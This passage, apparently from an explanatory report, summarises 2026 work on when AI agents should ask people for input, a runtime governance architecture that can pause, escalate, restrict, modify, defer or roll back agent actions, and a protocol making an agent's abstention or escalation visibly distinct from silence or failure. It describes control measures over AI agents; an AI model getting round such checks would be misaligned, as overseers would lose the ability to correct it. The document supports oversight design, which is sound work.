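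Each question also takes human attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that the right moment to ask depends on how busy the person is and what other agents need. An agent can ask early and continue with other parts of the task while it waits, or search for the missing information itself.

Software can also do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds six responses: pause, escalate to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. In this design, an action goes ahead only if every part of the control system approves it. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

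Whatever the default is, people need to know that the agent has used it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) requires that a decision to abstain or escalate look different from silence, a timeout or a crash. The database agent could send the engineers a short message every ten minutes, even while it waits for an answer. If the messages stop, the engineers know that the agent or its connection has failed and that nobody is looking after the database.
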